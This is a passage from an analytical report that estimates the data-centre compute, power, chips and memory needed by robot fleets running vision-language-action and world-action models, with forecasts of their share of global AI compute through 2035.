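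Thor is fast enough for many of today's VLAs. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas et al., 2026) tested π0.5 on a task in which two arms passed a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. Each request to the model took 144 milliseconds on Thor and about 60 on an A100, an older data-centre chip. The arms succeeded in 80% of attempts with either chip. On Thor's predecessor, Orin, a request took 440 milliseconds, and success fell to 30% because the arms kept finishing their planned movements and stopping before new ones arrived.

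However, Thor can't run every small model quickly. Xu and colleagues tested 18 open VLAs on it and found that a request took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, depending on the model. Model size explained little of the difference. The slowest, VLA-0, is only slightly larger than Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 but took 53 times as long, because it generates each movement one token at a time. Better software made π0.5 more than seven times faster on the same chip, so future robots may be able to run more capable models without new hardware.

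DreamZero runs far too slowly on Thor. Pohland and colleagues measured 19 seconds per request, though without most of Nvidia's optimisations. Larger VLAs would also be slow. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a version of π0 with 17 billion parameters would run at only about two updates a second on Thor, while one with 81 billion would run at almost ten on a B100, a data-centre chip. Their calculation assumes nearly perfect software. In a check against a real system, actual speeds were 73% to 83% of the predictions.

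*Enabling the Robotic Revolution* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined π0, GR00T N1.6 and DreamZero on modern hardware and concluded that smooth, responsive humanoid dexterity needs substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. Thor's success at passing the tape doesn't contradict this, because a humanoid with jointed fingers has many more joints to control and has to keep its balance. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on Jiang and colleagues' study for Nvidia, so the two studies are not independent.

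Tesla plans to run Optimus on its own onboard chip, AI5. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla says AI5 will go into Optimus around April 2027 and has "an order of magnitude" more computing power than AI4, the chip in its current cars. That multiple alone isn't enough to compare AI5 with Thor. If Optimus's whole model can run on AI5, even a million Optimus robots would add little to the demand on data centres, apart from the computing used for training.

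### Seven robots on one chip

In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots running DreamZero could share one B300 chip. Each reply gave a robot its next 1.6 seconds of motion, and the robot would stall if the reply took longer than that, including network and queueing time. The chip handled one request at a time and could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of replies arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot stalled.

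A B300 has about 2.3 times an H100's peak 16-bit speed, so sharing one among seven robots works out to about 0.33 H100e per robot. That is about one-fifteenth of the roughly 5 H100e in the two GB200s that Ye and colleagues used for one robot. Most of the saving comes from giving each robot new chunks less often. The B300 had to produce a chunk every 0.23 seconds to keep up with all seven robots, but each robot got a new one only every 1.6 seconds, compared with seven times a second for Ye and colleagues' robot.

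The result is optimistic for three reasons. Chiam and colleagues assumed a network delay of 10 milliseconds, which means the server is on the same site as the robots. They used a single refinement step without the retraining that Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero to prepare it for single-step use. They also did not check whether the robots could still do their tasks. If good movements required four refinement steps, and the extra steps slowed the B300 as much as they slowed Nvidia's system, the chip could serve only three robots, at about 0.8 H100e each.

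The test also allowed slow reactions. Ye and colleagues aimed for replies within about 0.2 seconds, but the slowest in the shared test took nearly six times as long. Meeting the 0.2-second target would leave little time for a second robot to wait in the queue, so each robot would need a whole B300. Seven robots per chip is a reasonable estimate for slow, predictable handling, but too many if the robots had to catch things or react to people.

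### Why a server can run more VLAs

A server can process several robots' requests together (batching), but this saves time only if one request would leave some of the chip's arithmetic units idle. One DreamZero request already keeps them busy, so processing seven together would take about seven times as long as processing one.

The last stage of a VLA leaves much more of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Each refinement in π0 requires reading 0.3 billion parameters, or 0.6 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 0.18 milliseconds to read them, but only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one robot. It could therefore do the arithmetic for five or six robots in the time it takes to read the parameters once.

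Chiam and colleagues say that a server's output rises almost in proportion to the number of VLA requests in a batch. Pohland and colleagues measured a smaller gain. An A100 took 0.16 seconds to answer four π0.5 requests together and 0.25 seconds to answer them one after another, so batching made it 1.6 times as fast. The gain was probably modest because, on data-centre chips, the arithmetic for images and text already uses most of the chip's capacity. Adamopoulos and colleagues used some of the remaining capacity by processing one robot's images while refining another's movements, which let a chip serve 1.5 times as many robots. But VLAs are cheaper to serve mainly because each request is much smaller.

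The robot's reaction time also limits batching. *MotionServe* (2026) explains that the server can delay a request to form a larger batch only while the robot still has movements left to carry out. In *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026), one H800, a Chinese-market chip with an H100's peak speed, could serve one robot running π0.5 if each reply had to arrive within a quarter of a second, eight robots within half a second, and all 32 that the researchers tried within a full second.

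| Test | Chips | Robots served | H100e per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiam and colleagues, DreamZero, 1.6-second limit | one B300 | 7 | 0.33 |
| *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets*, π0.5, 0.25-second limit | one H800 | 1 | 1 |
| *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets*, π0.5, 0.5-second limit | one H800 | 8 | 0.13 |
| *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets*, π0.5, 1-second limit | one H800 | at least 32 | 0.03 or less |
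| Pohland and colleagues, π0.5, batches of four | one A100 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Bansal and colleagues, π0.5, sorting bricks | one L40S | 10 | 0.04 |
| Adamopoulos and colleagues, eight different VLAs | four data-centre or workstation chips | 64 | 0.06 or less |

The last column converts each chip by its peak 16-bit speed. Extending the deadline from a quarter of a second to a full second changes the computing per robot about as much as switching from a VLA to a WAM. Faster software would narrow the gap, since π0.5 took 160 milliseconds per request on the H800, while the newer π0.7 can take as little as 38 milliseconds on an H100.

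These tests measure only the model that controls the arms. A mobile robot may also need to map its surroundings, and Pohland and colleagues found that this can take more computing than the VLA. One model that separates a picture into objects took 0.37 seconds per picture on an A100, and batching didn't speed it up. At one picture a second, that model would need about 0.12 H100e, more than π0.5 used in most of the shared tests. But a robot that stays at one workstation rarely needs a new map.

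### Onboard or on a server

Robots that stay in one building are the best candidates for a shared on-site server, which lets them use larger models and saves battery power. Jiang and colleagues calculate that even a gaming card connected by Wi-Fi would return π0's output sooner than a Thor chip inside the robot. The onboard chip would be faster if the robot had to use a distant cloud server or a slow mobile network.

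The network has to carry a lot of video as well as respond quickly. Lossless video from the three cameras on Pohland and colleagues' robot arms needed about 100 megabits a second, more than the 80 that Jiang and colleagues assume a 5G connection can upload. Stronger compression, which discards some detail, cut this to between 6.5 and 12 megabits a second but lowered the success rate. When the model ran on a small desktop computer, adding a network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way also lowered success from 80% to 70%, but a difference of two attempts in 20 is weak evidence that the delay did harm. Bansal and colleagues found that running robots' models remotely was still practical with delays of up to 50 milliseconds, about the time a message takes to cross the United States and return.

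Keeping some computing in the robot is safer, because a humanoid that loses its connection still has to stay upright, stop or sit down. Chiam and colleagues recommend timers that detect a lost connection and limits on how old a remote command can be. Sharing a server can also make many robots fail at once. If an eight-chip server running DreamZero for 56 robots broke down, all 56 would stop within about two seconds. Waymo's cars stopped in a similar way when their requests overwhelmed its remote staff.

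Privacy is another reason to process images onboard, because robots film workers, products and homes all day. A server inside the factory would also keep the video on the premises, but it uses the same scarce chips as a cloud data centre, so it still counts as AI compute in a forecast.

The amount of hardware needed per robot depends on how many robots share each chip. An onboard computer sits idle while its robot is charging or off shift, but a server can do other work during those hours. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a server needs less memory than the onboard computers it replaces once about five robots share each chip, and less chip-making capacity once about seven do. With DreamZero's seven robots per B300, sharing saves memory but takes about as much chip-making capacity as onboard computers, while sharing with VLAs would save both.

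For DreamZero, however, speed matters more than savings. Fifty-six Thors have about as much computing power as four B300s, or half the eight-chip server. Each Thor would take about 3 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of motion, so none of the robots could work properly. A robot can use a whole shared chip for a fraction of a second, so it gets its results sooner than it would from an onboard chip with the same average capacity.

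Robots will probably handle balance and safety onboard and leave heavy planning to a server wherever the connection is good enough. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on AI chips, consider this split inevitable. Helix shows why it is practical, since its planning layer sends the action layer only a single list of numbers. But developers have to choose the dividing line carefully. Jiang and colleagues found that running most of π0 on a server and only its movement stage on the robot would usually be slower than running everything onboard, because the server would have to send so much intermediate data. Robots with narrow jobs may keep their whole model onboard, as Figure's do, because a small model is enough.

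### A range for forecasts

The figures below are for a robot that uses a server for planning or movement, so a forecast must also estimate what share of robots do.

| Case | H100e per active robot | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.03 | a small VLA on a well-shared server, with up to a second to reply |
| Middle | 0.3 | a WAM like DreamZero with seven robots per B300, or a much larger VLA |
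| High | 5 | a WAM on two GB200s of its own, or π0.7 and its image model on five dedicated H100s |

The low figure is close to what several tests have already achieved, and more efficient models could need less. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a VLA that runs 32 times a second on an older gaming card. If each robot made two requests a second, 16 robots could share the card, each using about 0.01 H100e. The middle figure allows for larger models. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a VLA with 81 billion parameters, 30 times the size of π0, would use about 0.4 H100e at two requests a second.

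The middle figure applies only to recent chips. Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero with 4-bit arithmetic, which a B300 does very quickly and an H100 doesn't support. A server with actual H100s would need considerably more than 0.3 of a chip per robot. All three figures allow for the gaps between requests while robots are working, but not for spare chips or hours when the robots are switched off.

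The high figure is realistic for research but probably not for a large fleet. If an H100e costs $2 an hour, five would cost $10, almost as much as the $10.80 hourly cost of the illustrative robot. The middle figure would add only 60 cents an hour. A factory owner would pay the $10 only if the better model greatly raised the robot's output or replaced most of its human supervision. For robots that use a server, the most likely value over the next few years is between the low and middle figures, because most current models are small VLAs and sharing a chip is already practical.

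## When robot fleets would add a material load to AI compute

The load on data centres is the number of working robots multiplied by the computing each one needs. The working fleets that bank forecasts imply for 2030 would use less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute, even if every robot ran a large model on a server. That share could reach 1% in the 2030s if factories build robots by the tens of millions, or sooner if each robot uses far more computing than today's models need.

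### From robots to chips and megawatts

In the test by Chiam and colleagues, one B300 chip served seven robots running DreamZero, Nvidia's world action model. At that rate, a million robots working at once would need about 143,000 chips, which would draw up to 200 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. One B300 could serve about 75 robots running a small vision-language-action model (VLA), assuming 0.03 H100-equivalents (H100e) per robot, the low estimate for an efficiently shared server. If every robot carries a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's onboard computer, computing its movements adds nothing to the data-centre load and draws power from its battery.

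| Robots working at once | DreamZero on a server | Small VLA on a server | Thor in every robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14,000 B300s, 20 MW | 1,300 B300s, 2 MW | 100,000 Thors, 4 to 13 MW |
| 1 million | 143,000 B300s, 200 MW | 13,000 B300s, 19 MW | 1 million Thors, 40 to 130 MW |
| 10 million | 1.43 million B300s, 2 GW | 130,000 B300s, 190 MW | 10 million Thors, 0.4 to 1.3 GW |

The server figures leave out cooling, networking and other overheads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, implies about 2.5 times, with AI data centres using about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025 and their chips 11.8 of that. A million robots running DreamZero would therefore need 400 to 500 megawatts in all, about as much as the training capacity Tesla planned for the end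 of 2026.

The illustrative robot in the cost comparison works 5,000 hours a year, or 57% of the time, which lowers the number of chips a fleet needs. But ChinaTalk estimated that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number by about as much. Dividing the whole fleet by seven therefore still gives about the right number of B300s.

The conversion from B300s to H100-equivalents (H100e) depends on how chip speed is measured. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed. Halving the precision usually doubles a chip's speed, so the 16-bit ratio of 2.3 H100s per B300 should hold at 8 bits too. At that ratio, each robot needs 0.33 H100e, and a million robots need 330,000. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) uses total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. It lists 60,000 for the B300 and 15,800 for the H200, which has the same rated speed as an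 H100. The ratio is higher on this measure, at 3.8, because it includes the B300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which DreamZero uses.

At the higher ratio, a million robots would need about 540,000 H100e, but their share of the world's compute would rise by less. The same change of measure would also raise the world total, because Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, already made up half of the world's peak 8-bit capacity in mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

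### How much AI compute there is

At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, chipmakers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. If chips again take three months to enter use, about 42 million will be operating at the end of 2026.

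Three checks support this estimate. First, running the same growth rate backwards gives sales of 13 million H100e in 2025, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled that year. Second, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That would be 22% of the estimated world total for the quarter, the same share Google had at the end of 2025. Third, Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. Since each dollar also buys about a third more computing power every year, the computing power Nvidia shipped probably grew between 2.5-fold and threefold.

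The estimate could still be off by a third or more, because Epoch AI's ranges for most chips extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. But the robot load is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, so better chip statistics would hardly improve the forecast.

Broadcom's shipments also help show how small the robot load is. In theory, the TPUs it shipped in those three months could run DreamZero for about 6 million robots. Goldman Sachs's sales forecast implies a productive fleet of only about 460,000 at the end of 2030, if 30% of that year's new robots do paid, repeated work.

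Predicting the stock of AI compute in 2030 is much harder. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 1.7 billion H100e would be operating by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Even with that improvement, that many H100e would need around 550 gigawatts, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States. Growth will almost certainly slow before then. Epoch AI already sees some signs of slowing, though they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

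If spending on AI chips stopped growing now and the computing that a dollar buys kept doubling about every two and a half years, the stock would reach about 360 million H100e by the end of 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. That is probably too low, because spending is still growing. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double to about $115 billion in 2027 and to double again in 2028, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

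The calculations below assume that the stock doubles every year, which gives 670 million H100e at the end of 2030. It would reach about 168 million at the end of 2028, somewhat below the projection of 200 million that Satariano and colleagues cite. Recent forecasts of this kind have been fairly accurate so far. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, and the current trend would give about 105 million.

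### The fleet needed to reach 1%

On these estimates, a material load is 420,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and 6.7 million at the end of 2030. The table shows how many working robots would use 1% and 10% of the world's AI compute.

| Computing per robot | 1%, end of 2026 | 10%, end of 2026 | 1%, end of 2030 | 10%, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 H100e (small VLA, well-shared server) | 14 million | 140 million | 220 million | 2.2 billion |
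| 0.33 H100e (DreamZero, seven robots per B300) | 1.3 million | 13 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| 5 H100e (chips dedicated to one robot) | 84,000 | 840,000 | 1.3 million | 13 million |

The 4,000 to 8,000 humanoids doing productive work today would use at most 0.006% of AI compute if they all ran DreamZero, and many of them use no data-centre compute.

The thresholds rise 16-fold in four years because other uses of AI keep growing, so a robot fleet has to double every year to keep its share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so at a 10% load, all the world's robots would use about as much compute as one leading AI developer.

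### Dates under three cases

The slow case uses Deutsche Bank's sales forecast and keeps the share of new robots that do useful work at 10%. The middle case uses Goldman's forecast, and the share rises to 30% in 2030 and stays there. In the demand-shock case, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and every robot built after that does useful work. Production reaches 3 million a year by the end of 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, and then doubles every year.

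In all three cases, each robot has 0.33 H100e of compute and a working life of four years. AI compute doubles every year until 2030 and then grows by 40% a year, a little faster than chip performance per dollar.

| Case | Working robots, end of 2030 | Share of AI compute | Working robots, end of 2035 | Share of AI compute | Year the share reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 130,000 | 0.006% | 420,000 | 0.004% | not by 2035 |
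| Middle | 460,000 | 0.02% | 4.7 million | 0.04% | not by 2035 |
| Demand shock | 3 million | 0.15% | 130 million | 1.2% | 2035 |

In the slow case, the share falls because AI compute grows faster than the fleet. In the middle case, the fleet grows tenfold in five years but the share only doubles. Including wheeled general-purpose robots, which the banks leave out, would not change the overall conclusion, even if they were as numerous as humanoids.

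The demand-shock date is 2032 if production reaches 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030, the most that Denain and Rivière think plausible without unusual luck. Reaching 1% in 2035 from the lower starting point takes nearly 100 million new robots a year, slightly more than the world's annual vehicle production. A demand shock would also probably follow from a large advance in AI generally, which would increase demand for computing in offices and laboratories too and so raise the threshold.

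The timing depends heavily on how AI compute grows after 2030. If it stopped growing at 670 million H100e, perhaps because of a shortage of electricity or money, the shock case would reach 1% in 2033. The middle case would reach it around 2039, provided sales kept growing at the rate Goldman expects for the early 2030s. Robots could therefore become a material part of AI demand because growth elsewhere had slowed.

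### What would bring the dates forward

For the middle case to reach 1% in 2030, each robot would have to use about 15 H100e, 44 times as much as a robot sharing a B300. A model ten times the size of DreamZero would raise the share to only about 0.2%, while one a hundred times the size would raise it to 2.3%, with each robot using 33 H100e.

The cost of running such a model is a serious obstacle. If an H100e costs $2 an hour today and its price falls as fast as chips improve, it will cost about 66 cents an hour in 2030. A robot using 33 of them would then cost $22 an hour in computing alone, twice the total hourly cost of the illustrative robot. That could make sense for a robot that worked as fast as a person and needed no minder, because it would cost about $28 per hour of human work, just below the $30.50 that Agility uses as the hourly cost of an American warehouse worker. It would not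 make sense in China, or for a robot at today's throughput.

The larger model would also be too slow on one chip. The B300 takes about 0.2 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of motion with DreamZero, so a model a hundred times larger would take about 20 seconds. Developers would have to split each request across many chips, which always loses some efficiency.

Continuous reasoning is a more plausible source of high load. In the gripper tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used over 12 million tokens per task even when π0.5 handled the movements. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but if each token uses 100 billion parameters, one task would keep an H100 busy for about 1.7 hours at 40% of its peak speed. At six such tasks an hour, each robot would need 10 H100e, and the middle-case fleet would use about 0.7% of the world's compute in 2030.

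This is probably an overestimate. Many of those tokens are probably earlier images and text that the robot resends with each call, and a server can store the results of processing them instead of recomputing them. Factories are also unlikely to use a frontier model for routine jobs. But the calculation shows that how robots use frontier models could matter more for AI compute than how many robots there are.

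Peak operations are a poor measure of supply for this kind of reasoning. On Epoch AI's index of agentic inference, which gives more weight to memory, one GB300 equals eight H200s, far more than the ratio of their peak speeds. By that measure, the world's capacity is growing faster than the H100e count, so the threshold would rise faster too. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, however, because the next generation of chips is only about 2.2 times as good.

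**Home robots.** Metaculus forecasters expected 3.5 million home robots to be sold by the end of 2030. Homes are less likely than factories to have their own server, so their robots are more likely to rely on data centres. But each robot may work only two hours a day, and 3.5 million running DreamZero for that long would use about 0.03% of AI compute. If they all worked at the same time in the evening, data centres would need about 0.17% of AI compute to run them. Homes matter more in the long run. The 3 billion humanoids that Bank of America forecasts for 2060 would need about a billion H100e, 24 times the present world total, but nobody knows how much compute other AI will use by then.

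Training by robot developers could reach 1% of AI compute before robot fleets do, but today that would take about ten companies, each running a training effort as large as Grok 4's year-round.

Humanoid sales would not pay for 1% of AI compute. At $2 per H100e-hour, 1% of today's AI compute costs about $7.4 billion a year, while the whole humanoid industry had revenue of about $440 million in 2025. By 2030, 1% would cost about $39 billion a year even at the lower price, more than the $27 billion of humanoid sales that Goldman forecasts. A few rich companies could cover the gap for some years, as Tesla and Google already fund robotics from other businesses, so training is still the more likely way for robots to become a material load before 2030.

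### What would push them back

The dates in the table assume that every working robot uses a server. But Figure runs its robots' models onboard and Tesla intends to do the same, and both have some of the largest production plans. If half of all robots ran their models onboard, every share in the table would halve.

More efficient models would have a larger effect. TurboVLA could in principle control a robot with about 0.01 H100e, and at that level even the demand-shock fleet would use less than 0.04% of AI compute in 2035. Developers have a strong incentive to make models smaller, because smaller models also react faster. They may instead use efficiency gains to make models more capable, as chatbot developers have often done, but a robot that only moves boxes benefits less from the extra capability.

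A robot that works one 40-hour shift a week is active 24% of the time, less than half as much as the illustrative robot. Its owner would save little on computing if all the other robots in the region worked the same shift, because the data centre would still need enough chips for the daytime peak. But the data centre could rent those chips to other customers at night, so the robots' idle hours would affect the price of robot computing more than they would affect the world's total demand for chips.

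### China's share of the load

Robot fleets could use a large share of China's AI compute even if they used only a small share of the world's. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e of chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million H100e, or about a tenth of the world's compute.

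Robots in China can't easily use servers in America. The tests of remote control allowed a network delay of at most about 50 milliseconds, and a round trip across the Pacific takes longer. If a million robots ran DreamZero and 78% of them were in China, those in China would need over 250,000 H100e, or about 13% of the country's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. The stock has grown since then, but if the proportions stayed the same, robots would use a share of China's AI compute six to eight times as large as their share of the world's.

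The United States also doesn't allow Nvidia to sell the B300 to China. MUFG gives Huawei's Ascend 910C a total processing performance of 12,000, a fifth of the B300's, so the same robots would need about five times as many Ascend chips. Chinese robot makers therefore have more reason than American ones to use small models and onboard computers. China is the first place to look for early evidence of robots straining the supply of AI compute.

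### Chips and memory for onboard computers

Robots with onboard computers still need advanced chips, so they compete with data centres for capacity at the factories that make those chips. Nvidia's previous robot computer, Orin, used an older Samsung process. Its successor, Thor, uses the same TSMC process as Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, and Chiam and colleagues expect later robot computers to share a process with Nvidia's later data-centre chips.

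For now, robots would add little to the demand for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a million robot chips of about 400 square millimetres each would take about 10,000 wafers, the silicon discs that chip factories cut into individual chips, and that serving seven robots from one data-centre chip takes about as much silicon as giving each robot its own. Based on those two figures, all the AI computing sold in 2026 would take roughly a million wafers if it came from B300s, and a million robots a year would add about 1% to that total.

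| Robots built per year, each with a Thor-class chip | Wafers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 13 million GB |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 128 million GB |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1.3 billion GB |
| 30 million | 300,000 | 3.8 billion GB |

Chiam and colleagues expect the supply of wafers to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030. The estimate fits the table, since 30 million robots would need nearly a third as many wafers as the AI industry uses today. Given these numbers, Elon Musk's argument that suppliers can't make enough chips for Optimus seems doubtful for the first few million robots, but more reasonable for the 10 million a year that Tesla has in mind for Austin.

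Musk could still be right for a commercial reason. Chiam and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75% or more on a Blackwell chip and in the mid-60s on a robot computer. While both are scarce, Nvidia earns more by using its wafers for data-centre chips, and a robot maker that orders a few thousand Thor computers is a minor customer. A company can avoid this problem by designing its own chip, as Tesla does, but it must then secure its own manufacturing capacity at TSMC or Samsung.

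Memory may run short sooner than wafers. A Thor has 128 gigabytes, twice as much as an Orin and four times as much as the computer before Orin. Ten million Thors would hold as much memory as about 100 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. The same companies make memory for phones, robots and AI chips, and data centres are taking most of the new capacity. Epoch AI judged that fast memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts.

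Chiam and colleagues estimate that sharing a server takes as much memory capacity as onboard computers when each B300 serves five robots. At seven robots per B300, sharing would take about 30% less, and with 75 small VLAs per chip, over 90% less. A lasting memory shortage would therefore push robot makers towards shared servers and raise the data-centre load, even though it reduced the total hardware needed per robot.

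### Whether robots will be the next large source of demand

Nvidia's accounts show that robots are far from becoming the main source of growth in computing demand, though some investors buy chip stocks partly because they expect this to happen. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion. Its Edge Computing category brought in $8.2 billion, which includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network equipment and cars as well as robotics.

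Mint's *Nvidia wants to run the world’s robots. China is an eager customer* gives a closer figure, about $10 billion a year in Nvidia revenue from "physical AI", which covers robots, cars and drones. That is about 3% of Nvidia's total revenue of $303 billion over the four quarters to July. Humanoids can account for very little of it. If each of this year's 55,000 or so humanoids carried $3,000 worth of Nvidia chips, those chips would bring in $165 million, less than 2% of physical AI revenue.

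Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, expected physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade. That is 26% a year if it takes the full ten years, whereas Nvidia's data-centre revenue has recently more than doubled in a single year. At that rate, physical AI would become a smaller part of Nvidia's business unless data-centre growth fell below 26% a year. At $100 billion a year, physical AI would earn less than the data-centre business now earns in a quarter. Huang had every reason to be optimistic about the robot market, but even his forecast doesn't support the stronger claim.

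The investors' case is better over a longer period. If a robot saves its owner $10 an hour and uses 0.33 H100e, the owner could pay up to $30 per H100e-hour before the robot stopped being worthwhile, 15 times the price assumed here. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the supply of chips to run them. Robot owners could outbid many of the other users for those chips. The number of robots could also keep growing long after the present boom in AI agents has levelled off.

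But the same arithmetic also shows why robots will add little demand for compute at first. At $2 per H100e-hour, that robot's owner would spend far less on computing than on the machine, its maintenance and the people who look after it. Most of the money spent on the first million robots will go to motors, gearboxes and hands. Robots would become a large source of compute demand only if owners found that much bigger models made their robots much more productive, and then bought tens of millions of robots.
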